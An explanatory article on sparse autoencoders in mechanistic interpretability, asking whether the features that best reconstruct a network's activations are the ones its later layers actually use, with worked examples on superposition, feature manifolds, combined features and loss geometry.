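# Do the features that explain a neural network's data also explain its behaviour?

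## Two meanings of "feature" and how sparse autoencoders look for them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Training produces the network's internal steps by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, so researchers have to reconstruct the steps from the result. They usually begin by breaking the network's internal activity into parts small enough to study one at a time, called features. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the word has no satisfying formal definition. In practice, it can mean either a pattern that helps describe the network's internal activity or a unit that the network's later computation works with. Sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for finding features,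 search for the patterns, and researchers hope that these are also the units the network works with.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in between. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it reads instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the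 softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Because each block only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the output of every block so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token position. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, a residual-stream activation has 768 numbers. The individual numbers have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour.

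*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points out that an activation reflects both the input text and the processing done by earlier layers. Later layers compute only from these activations, which makes activations an obvious place to look for the components of the network's computation. But an activation vector can also contain a lot of information that later layers don't use.

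### Why single neurons are poor units

Inside the feed-forward block, individual numbers do have a special role, because the block applies a non-linear function to each one separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each resulting number is a neuron. A neuron often stands for more than one thing, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

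One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in tiny networks trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

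Five arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so the features interfere. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. This interference does less harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and the ReLU can filter out some of the spurious readings. Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. "Toy Models of Superposition" describes how much of this carries over to real networks as very unclear, and superposition in language models is still a hypothesis.

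Neurons can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a calculation with four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one context, three tokens are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two contexts, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

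### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that features are directions, that there are more of them than dimensions, and that only a few are present on any one token. An activation is then roughly a sum of a few arrows from a long list, and the task is to find the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns one from many example activations. Its encoder takes an activation a and computes a longer vector z:

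z = ReLU(W a + b)

The entries of z are the latents. The decoder holds a dictionary D with one direction for each latent, and it rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of those directions:

â = D z + c

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

||a − â||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by λ, a number researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Researchers usually fix the dictionary directions at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions very long.

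For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, a = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with λ = 1 and no decoder offset. If the encoder's sums are −1, −2 and 4.5, the ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros, so z = (0, 0, 4.5), and the decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, for a loss of 4.75. An encoder that output (3, 4, 0) would rebuild the activation perfectly but have a higher loss, 7, because its penalty is larger. Even (0, 0, 5), which rebuilds the activation perfectly with one latent, has a loss of 5, so training favours a slightly shrunken copy. None of these numbers depends on what the network's next layer does with (3, 4).

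Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Both papers, like much of the literature, call the learned units "features", but "latent" is safer because it leaves open whether the unit matches anything in the network.

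Later designs still aim to reconstruct the activation, but they limit the number of active latents in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents on each token, so it needs no λ. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs, a simple method, partly because they scale well. Another reason was that an SAE's encoder resembles a feed-forward layer, so it should be about as good as one at separating features. They worried that a more sophisticated algorithm might find features in the activations even if the network itself cannot access those features.

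### How researchers score a dictionary

Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. It equals one minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, so a perfect copy scores 1 and a constant guess at the mean scores 0. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries reached at least 0.65. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Researchers typically plot a measure of reconstruction quality against L0. In *SAEBench*, a test suite for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call a good result on that curve necessary but not sufficient.

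Explained variance and L0 can be computed from activations alone. To find out whether a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour, researchers replace a with â in the middle of a run, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the predictions. KL divergence measures how far the new prediction is from the original. With p for the original probabilities and q for the new ones, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities change from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the KL divergence is about 0.037.

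Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the likelier token came next, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.223, a cross-entropy loss increase of 0.118. If the unlikely one did, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61. The altered network predicts that token better, but the KL divergence is still above zero. Averaged over a lot of text, a lossy reconstruction normally makes prediction worse. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) measured a loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small. Inserting a standard SAE with an L0 of about 69 in the middle of the network raised the loss by 0.145.

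Some papers rescale the figure into "loss recovered", where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros and 100% means leaving the network unchanged. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with the dictionary they studied most closely and 94.5% with a much larger one. Such percentages are hard to judge on their own, and compute can be an easier unit to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised the loss to a level typical of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

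Ablation means removing or replacing one part of a network's activity or weights to see how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired mostly on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation and ran the rest of the network, predictions of Arabic characters got worse. SAE training doesn't use these downstream effects, so a result like this is separate evidence that the latent is tied to something the network uses.

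People can't inspect millions of latents by hand, so automated interpretability scoring uses other language models to do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which an explainer model receives 40 short text snippets on which a latent fired, with the active tokens marked, and writes a one-line description. A scorer model then uses the description to predict which snippets in a fresh mix activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score.

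A high score therefore means that somebody could predict from the text when the latent will fire, but the score would be the same if later layers ignored the latent. Conversely, a latent can affect the output without having a simple description in terms of the input. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, that makes the model output words about reputation when it is switched on. They added a separate score, based on intervening in the network, to catch such cases. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues more generally that interpretation from activations is correlational and leaves the computational role of most latents unexamined.

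### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether their latents reflected the model or the data. They granted that correlations in the text could in theory survive the early layers and reappear as attractive latents. In May 2024, Braun and colleagues made this worry the focus of a paper, warning that SAEs may learn more about the dataset than about the network's computation, because a feature's effect on squared error need not match its importance for the network's performance.

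In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research named and roughly defined the two possible targets. Features of the activations are the set that gives the shortest description of a layer's activations, measured in bits. The SAE loss approximates this length, since using few latents and leaving a small error shortens the description, but only loosely: Bricken and colleagues tried using total information directly as a metric and found that it did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked. Features of the model are the set that makes the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. In this graph, every feature is a node, and an edge connects an earlier feature to each later one it helps compute. The best set gives the fewest edges, and separate clusters for parts of the network that do separate jobs.

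Suppose two networks have identical first halves and different second halves. Given the same text, they produce the same activations at the midpoint, so the shortest description of those activations is the same for both, and so is an SAE trained on them with the same settings. But the second halves may use quite different directions in the activations. If so, the networks' simplest causal graphs differ, and one dictionary cannot be right for both. Information about how a network uses its activations has to come from something other than the activations. Sharkey and colleagues make the related point that sparse dictionaries decompose what goes into and comes out of a network's mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves.

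Braun and colleagues use a more measurable notion. They call a feature functionally important if it is "important for explaining the network's behavior on the training distribution". Functional importance therefore depends on the text used to measure it. The Arabic latent is important on text that includes Arabic, but the same direction in the same network might explain nothing on a purely English corpus. Averages can also hide a direction that is decisive on rare inputs. Dictionaries depend on their training text in a similar way. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. Functional importance also doesn't show that something is a feature of the model, because a direction that blends two units of the computation can matter a great deal to the output without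 being either unit.

The two meanings of "feature" would pick out the same things if every activation were a sparse sum of directions from one fixed list of, say, a thousand, and the later layers read exactly those thousand. The shortest description of an activation would then give the directions present and their strengths, and the simplest causal graph would have the same directions as its nodes. An SAE with enough latents could find them by reconstruction alone, and Braun and colleagues accept that minimising squared error would, in that case, lead it to the functionally important features. SAEs have recovered the known features of toy models built this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, however, that if two of the directions always appear together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

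The behaviour of large dictionaries suggests that no such list exists. As a dictionary grows, one broad latent tends to break into many narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries, trained on a one-layer model, had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Braun and colleagues note that a large enough dictionary could hold a separate entry for every data point. Reconstruction error doesn't show whether the network itself makes any of these distinctions.

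## How activations come to contain structure the network does not use

The distinction between features of the activations and features of the model comes from Chughtai and Bushnaq's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at Apollo Research. The post bases its argument on four thought experiments, each describing a network in which an SAE would pick up a structure in one layer's activations while the later layers use something else. SAEs are the main example, but the argument is meant to cover any method that breaks up one layer's activations without looking at the rest of the network. Other researchers have tested networks closely similar to some of the imagined ones.

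### A curve that the network ignores

In the simplest case, a network takes in two numbers, x and y, and computes some function of them. The data points all lie on a complicated curve, so x and y are closely related, but the network does not use this relationship in its computation.

For example, suppose the network computes x + y, and every data point lies on a circle of radius 5, like (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). The shortest description of these points uses the circle, because the angle alone fixes both x and y. An SAE with enough latents could assign separate latents to different arcs of the circle, and a researcher might well find the pattern meaningful. But no step in the network's computation involves an angle. The points (3, 4) and (4, 3) are at different angles and give the same output, and the network would add 3 and 3 correctly even though (3, 3) isn't on the circle. A different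 network could use the angle in its later layers and still have exactly the same activations before those layers.

Chughtai and Bushnaq expect real networks to contain a lot of structure like this. Text reflects far more relationships in the world than a network of limited size can learn to use. Since the network computes its activations from the text, many of the unused relationships should remain in them. Describing the activations completely could then be harder than describing what the network does. The example doesn't show how much unused structure remains, because a layer can also discard information. In the residual stream, though, whatever the token vectors contain stays unless a later block cancels it.

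Looking at two layers instead of one doesn't automatically help. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from its input, so it does capture something about what the layer computes. One reader of the post imagined a layer that only rotates the plane, which turns the curve without changing its shape. A transcoder could predict this layer's output by dividing the incoming curve into pieces and predicting where each piece ends up. Its latents would then describe the curve, even though the layer rotates every point in the plane the same way. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed. They see transcoders and crosscoders (dictionaries trained on several layers at once) as a step in the right direction, but they doubt that the ordinary version of any public method can handle all their examples.

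### A curve cut into different pieces

A dictionary can also fail to match the features the network uses when the network does use the curve. Suppose the activations lie on a curve that winds through ten dimensions, and the network's later layers work with 100 directions. An SAE with 500 latents can approximate the curve well by giving each short segment its own latent. The network's directions divide most of the curve more coarsely than the latents do, but may divide it much more finely along a few stretches that matter for the network's task. Nothing in the activations distinguishes those stretches, because their importance depends on what later layers do with them. Some of the 500 latents may resemble some of the 100 directions, but most will not.

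Chughtai and Bushnaq report segments of this kind in GPT-2 small. The model adds a vector to each token to record its position in the text, just before the first layer. SAEs trained on the input to the first layer learn latents that divide up the curve formed by these position vectors.

The number of pieces depends on the size of the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from the same circle. The latents spread out around the circle, and each fired on a smaller arc when there were more of them. This lowers the sparsity penalty because, as with the activation (3, 4) earlier, one latent pointing directly at a point needs less total strength than two along the axes.

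This slicing could use up a dictionary's latents. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents used most of them on a single common curve and found only 3 million features. But they also have evidence that the problem may be mild. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, which they consider more realistic, SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a latent needs a threshold to fire only on a narrow arc, and a ReLU latent with a threshold can't keep its strength proportional to the distance. Fine slicing should also leave many latents pointing in nearly the same direction, and they didn't find large numbers of these in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model. They leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way.

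Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for curved structure in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wrote sentences that varied one thing at a time, such as a temperature, an age, a colour or a day of the week, and recorded activations at layer 19. The activations formed smooth shapes, with the days of the week arranged in a loop. They then moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. These shapes therefore affect the model's output, unlike the circle in the x + y example. The experiment doesn't show whether the later layers divide a shape into pieces, or where.

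Bhalla and colleagues first tested what SAEs do with such shapes on artificial data made from 48 known ones, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. They trained TopK SAEs on the data and varied how many latents could be active at once. With very few active latents, the SAEs split each shape among unrelated groups of latents, which the paper calls shattering. With about four, they came closest to compact capture, in which the same small group of latents fires for every point on a shape and works like a set of coordinate axes. With more, the shape was diluted, meaning that many overlapping latents fired for each point and no small group accounted for the whole shape.

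SAEs on Llama were in the diluted state. The researchers trained five SAE designs and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, rebuilding a shape took many more latents than the shape has dimensions, so good reconstruction didn't ensure a coherent description. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others followed the decade.

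The borders between pieces also varied with the type of SAE. For the days of the week, TopK SAEs tended to divide the space by angle, while SAEs with the sum-of-strengths penalty divided it along straight lines. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE design builds in assumptions about how a network arranges concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts the SAE can detect.

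*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the interpretability company that did this work, gives an example of how this affects interpretation. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the temperature curve, and another, labelled as being about extreme heat, fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a researcher would not learn from either that the model has a continuous temperature scale.

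Bhalla and colleagues can partly reassemble these shapes by grouping latents whose firing patterns depend on each other, including latents that avoid firing together because they cover different parts of a shape. This recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. It also relies only on firing patterns, so on its own it can't show whether the network uses the shapes it finds.

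### Colour, shape and the coloured shape

In the third construction, which has no curves, a layer represents four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape independently. A dictionary with separate entries for blue, red, square and circle would match what those layers read, but it needs two active latents for every object. A dictionary with one entry for each coloured shape needs only one. Both dictionaries have four entries and can rebuild the activations, so the sparsity penalty will lead an SAE to learn the coloured shapes. Chughtai and Bushnaq think adjusting the penalty probably wouldn't change this.

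The example builds on one in Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023), which compares what a later neuron can do with each kind of unit. If a layer has a separate neuron for every coloured shape, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles, by giving positive weights to only the first two shapes' neurons. If the layer has separate colour and shape neurons, no weighted sum can do this. The scores for a black circle and a white triangle add up to the same total as those for a black triangle and a white circle, because each total includes the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once. The first two scores therefore can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it.

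A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a labelled property from activations. Its success doesn't establish which units a network has. Olah points out that a probe for "red" would succeed even on the layer with one neuron per coloured shape, because it could add up the activations of the neurons for red shapes. It would be odd to conclude that this layer has a "red" feature.

Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. In the discussion of the post, Chughtai and Bushnaq gave an example in which each of the two factors has nine possible values, with an average of three active at once. A dictionary of all 81 combinations then needs nine active latents, one for each pair of active values, while a dictionary of the 18 separate values needs six. In general, with k active values in each factor, the combined dictionary needs k² active latents and the separate one needs 2k.

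| Active values in each factor (k) | Combined dictionary (k²) | Separate dictionary (2k) | Sparser choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Combined |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | Separate |

The count assumes that a combined latent fires whenever both of its parts are present. An SAE's simple encoder would tend to behave this way because it gives every pairing that is present the same score.

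None of these numbers depends on the later layers. A network might use the 81 combinations because they suit its next computation, and the 18 separate values would still score better on an SAE's training objective. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that a decomposition like this isn't unique until researchers add an assumption, usually sparsity. That assumption can make the decomposition unique without making it the one the network uses.

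Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) had already tested a version of this example in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They trained tiny networks to compress four features into two dimensions and then rebuild them. The features came in two sets of two, like the colours and shapes, and each input contained one from each set. SAEs trained on the two-dimensional activations mostly learned combinations of features. When three quarters of the inputs contained just one feature, more of the SAEs found the individual features, but still not reliably. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the individual features if each set had many more of them, because any particular combination would then be rare.

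Readers objected that the SAEs hadn't failed at anything. The same activations could have come from a different choice of four features, so the data held no information about the original ones. One reader added that the sparsity penalty favours the combinations for the same reason it favours extra latents on the circle. Anders accepted much of this. But the toy network had to output the four original features separately, so its output weights do distinguish them, and training an SAE on the middle of the network doesn't involve those weights. The experiment therefore fits Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument well, even if the SAEs can't be blamed for missing something that wasn't in their data.

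### Directions left over from a calculation

The other examples start from patterns in the data. Networks can also create unused structure themselves, as a by-product of computing something else.

Suppose a feed-forward block has to compute x² from a number x. None of its neurons can square a number, so it approximates the curve with a weighted sum of ten ReLU neurons, each of which is zero on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. Three neurons are enough to show the idea for x between 0 and 3. Suppose they compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the block adds their values with weights 1, 2 and 2. At x = 3, the neurons' values are 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. At x = 2.5, the values are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the output is 6.5, close to the correct 6.25.

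Later layers receive only this weighted sum. If the neurons' values changed from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 3, 0), the sum would still be 9. The sum depends only on how far the values lie along the direction (1, 2, 2), so changes along the two directions at right angles to it have no effect. With ten neurons, nine directions would have no effect.

The neurons' values don't show which direction is important. If the output weights were 1, 0 and 0, the block would return x instead of x², but the neurons' values would be the same. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect that an SAE would find a number of directions, probably none of them x². They expect the same of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. One reader who tried PCA found main directions that roughly matched the neurons' responses to positive and negative inputs. The reader found the right direction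 by applying PCA to gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each neuron changes. In this network the gradients are the output weights, so the method that worked used information from the next step.

In such a small network, anyone can find the important direction by looking at the output weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore describe a larger version, with 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions. Each function needs ten neurons, so the average neuron takes part in 20 functions. Each function occupies its own ten-dimensional subspace. These subspaces overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters to later layers. Functions that check whether a logical statement is true would leave the same kind of unused structure as smooth functions like x².

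An SAE trained on this layer might look successful. Many of its latents would lie roughly in the part of the space that belongs to one function, so they would fire on related inputs and their descriptions would almost make sense. Researchers would notice the problem only when they tried to trace the latents' effects on the next layer and found a tangle of connections.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq later went further and argued that the features a network uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. The x² example shows how this could happen. Later layers receive only one quantity, which isn't enough to reconstruct the values of the ten neurons, so any dictionary that does reconstruct them must include directions those layers never read.

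Nobody knows how common these leftovers are in real networks. One reader doubted, from experience with existing SAEs, that there are enough of them to overwhelm a dictionary. The reader also suggested that a transcoder could find x². Chughtai and Bushnaq thought an ordinary transcoder probably could, but with difficulty, because it would have to combine many latents to form x².

### Does the choice of decomposition matter?

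Some readers of the post accepted the examples but questioned their importance. One argued that there is no real fact about whether a network uses "red square" or "red" and "square", because both are human translations of something that isn't in human terms. If a later layer responds to red, that will show up in the combined effects of "red square" and "red circle", so a researcher who has only those two latents hasn't misrepresented anything. On this view, knowing which human concepts a network represents would already be a huge achievement, whatever units the network uses.

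Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that this defence would work equally well for raw neurons. The neurons' values describe a layer's activations with no reconstruction error, and every feature is some combination of them. If it is enough that researchers could recover the right units with further work, they don't need an SAE. The reader thought this was fair but still saw a big difference between a list of recognisable concepts and a list of neuron values.

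The objection is correct about inputs the dictionary already covers, provided that the effects add up. But the combined description is more complicated. With nine colours and nine shapes, one connection from "red" to a later layer becomes nine connections, one for each red shape. The combined description may also fail on new inputs. If a dictionary has no entry for red triangles, it doesn't predict how the network will treat one, whereas a network that reads colour separately will treat it as red. Effects also don't always add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes removing selected latents' contributions alone and in groups, while keeping the rest of the activation fixed, to check whether the effect of removing a group equals the sum of the separate effects.

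Other readers thought that looking at downstream effects would solve most of the problem, because ablating or strengthening latents should expose a curve the network ignores. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that these readers had conceded the main claim, which is only that a layer's activations aren't enough on their own. They also doubted that such a test identifies the right units, because a direction close to one of the model's features would change the output too, and researchers don't know in advance exactly what should happen when they remove a true feature.

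Ignoring the data would be the opposite mistake. One reader pointed out that the same weights could be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another. A complete account of how a classifier separates A from B doesn't show whether the classifier is safe unless somebody knows what A and B are. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest keeping activations and adding information from other layers, gradients or the weights. They also mention guessing in advance how a network organises its computation, but note that researchers currently hope to learn this from good decompositions, so the approach may be circular.

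Researchers still disagree about how much they can learn from activations before they need this extra information. Many hope to decompose each layer first and then repair the result by merging some latents and discarding those that reflect only the data. Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples prove that this starting point can be wrong, but not that it usually is. They agreed with a reader that they had no conclusive argument, and said this was why they didn't call the approach doomed outright in their title. The same reader suggested decomposing toy networks that researchers have fully reverse-engineered, one layer at a time, and comparing the results with the known answer.

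## What the reconstruction loss rewards

An SAE with a limited number of latents can't rebuild every activation exactly, so training has to trade some errors against others. The reconstruction loss depends only on an error's length, but the error's effect on the network's output also depends on its direction.

### From an error in the activation to a change in the output

Let e = â − a be an SAE's reconstruction error at one token position. The later layers turn this error into a change in the logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. For a small error, this change is close to Je, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each logit changes with each number in the activation. In GPT-2 small, J has 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 768 columns.

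Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences among the logit changes matter. For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. The matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ computes this variance from the vector of probabilities p. Together, the two steps give

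KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe, with G = JᵀFJ

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this formula in *FishBack* to find ways of changing a model's behaviour with few side effects. The formula has no term proportional to e because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when there is no error, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that the curvature of the network's own layers drops out for the same reason, so G describes exactly how the divergence starts to grow.

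Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the activation has two numbers. Raising the first number by 1 raises the first token's logit by 2. Raising the second number by 1 raises both logits by 5. An error of 0.1 in the first number changes the first token's logit by 0.2 and leaves the second's unchanged. The probability-weighted variance of these changes is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0036, and the KL divergence is about half that, 0.0018. An error of 0.1 in the second number changes both logits by 0.5, which has no effect on the prediction. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases.

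Squared error treats every direction alike, which amounts to replacing G with the identity matrix. In GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues could compute the matrix exactly, G's eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. These eigenvalues measure how sensitive the output is along each of G's main directions, so two errors of the same length can differ in their effect on the output by a factor of more than a million.

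G also changes from token to token, because J and p do, so a direction that has no effect on one prediction may strongly affect another. This version of the formula covers only the prediction at a single position, although the same activation can affect predictions at later positions through attention.

The formula is accurate only for small changes. When the prediction in the earlier example moved from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the true KL divergence was 0.037, and the formula gives 0.030. If the prediction moves only to 89% and 11%, the true divergence is 0.00052 and the formula gives 0.00051. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) checked the formula on 11 models with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For small changes to the activations, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and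 all 99 ratios were between 0.948 and 1.224. The formula is much less accurate over longer distances. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) used G in several ways to estimate how much GPT-2's predictions differ between prompts, and one of these estimates had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the real differences.

SAE errors are often not small. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, for example, left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying sensitive directions than for predicting how much damage a given SAE will do.

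Squared error may still be a useful guide in practice. Picozzi switched off active SAE latents one at a time in Pythia-410M, a small research model, and measured the effect on the output in 303 cases. The estimate from G ranked the effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997, but the latent's activation strength alone reached 0.896. When dictionary directions have length one, that strength equals the length of the change to the activation. So latents that mattered more for reconstruction usually mattered more for the output too. However, all 303 cases involved latents the SAE had learned, so they can't show what it had left out.

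### Choosing one direction to keep

A small example shows how the loss can leave out the wrong thing. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, u and v, both with a mean of zero. The variance of u is 9 and the variance of v is 1. The network's output is

y = 0.1u + 2v

and the dictionary has room for only one of them. Whichever part it drops, the reconstruction replaces with zero.

| Part kept | Squared error in the activation | Squared error in the output |
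|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 2² × 1 = 4 |
| v | 9 | 0.1² × 9 = 0.09 |

Minimising the reconstruction loss keeps u, which explains 90% of the variance in the activation but only about 2% of the variance in the output. Keeping v instead would explain 10% of the activation's variance and about 98% of the output's. The reconstruction loss depends only on the variance of the part that is dropped, while the output error depends on that variance times the square of the weight that the next step gives the part. Keeping u would minimise both only if the weight on u were at least 2/3 instead of 0.1.

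The choice also depends on the scale of the activations, which can change without affecting the network's behaviour. Suppose an earlier layer divides u by 10 and the output weight on u rises from 0.1 to 1 to compensate. The network still computes the same y from the same inputs, but the variance of u falls to 0.09, so reconstruction now keeps v. Picozzi points out more generally that a network's input-output behaviour doesn't determine a coordinate system for its activations, whereas ordinary distances between activations depend on the coordinates. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) suggests basing the reconstruction objective on the model's predictions instead, but leaves this to future work.

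The conflict would disappear if the dictionary had room for both u and v. Real dictionaries have far more room than this one, but their reconstructions still contain errors. Directions like u also exist in real models. Braun and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small that has high variance and little effect on the output.

A single direction can also dominate the usual scores. Some models have massive activations, a few values so large that up to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction. At 99.9%, an SAE that reconstructs that direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance loses only about 0.03 percentage points of explained variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

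### Important features with little variance

The example assumes that a network might give a low variance to something it relies on heavily. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that ordinary training can produce this. They trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about lists of 32 binary numbers. The easy question was whether one particular number in the list was 1. The hard one was whether the sum of four other numbers was odd, which a network can't answer by adding up evidence from each number separately. The networks answered both questions perfectly on new lists.

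The researchers then looked at the last layer before the output. There, the network only has to read off each answer with a weighted sum, so both answers have the same role. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature for only about 5%. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the activations formed two clusters, one for each possible answer to the easy question, and the hard feature was barely noticeable. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network answers one simple question.

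Part of the reason is that the network learns the easy feature first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard question before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and the intermediate results can spread over many directions. The researchers therefore also counted the variance from every pattern of the four relevant inputs, not just from the final answer. The gap disappeared only when they did this for networks that had learned the hard question first.

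These networks are tiny, but the researchers found similar biases in transformers and image networks. An SAE with enough latents could represent both features. If it could represent only one, dropping the hard feature would add about a tenth as much squared error as dropping the easy one, but the network would lose just as many correct answers.

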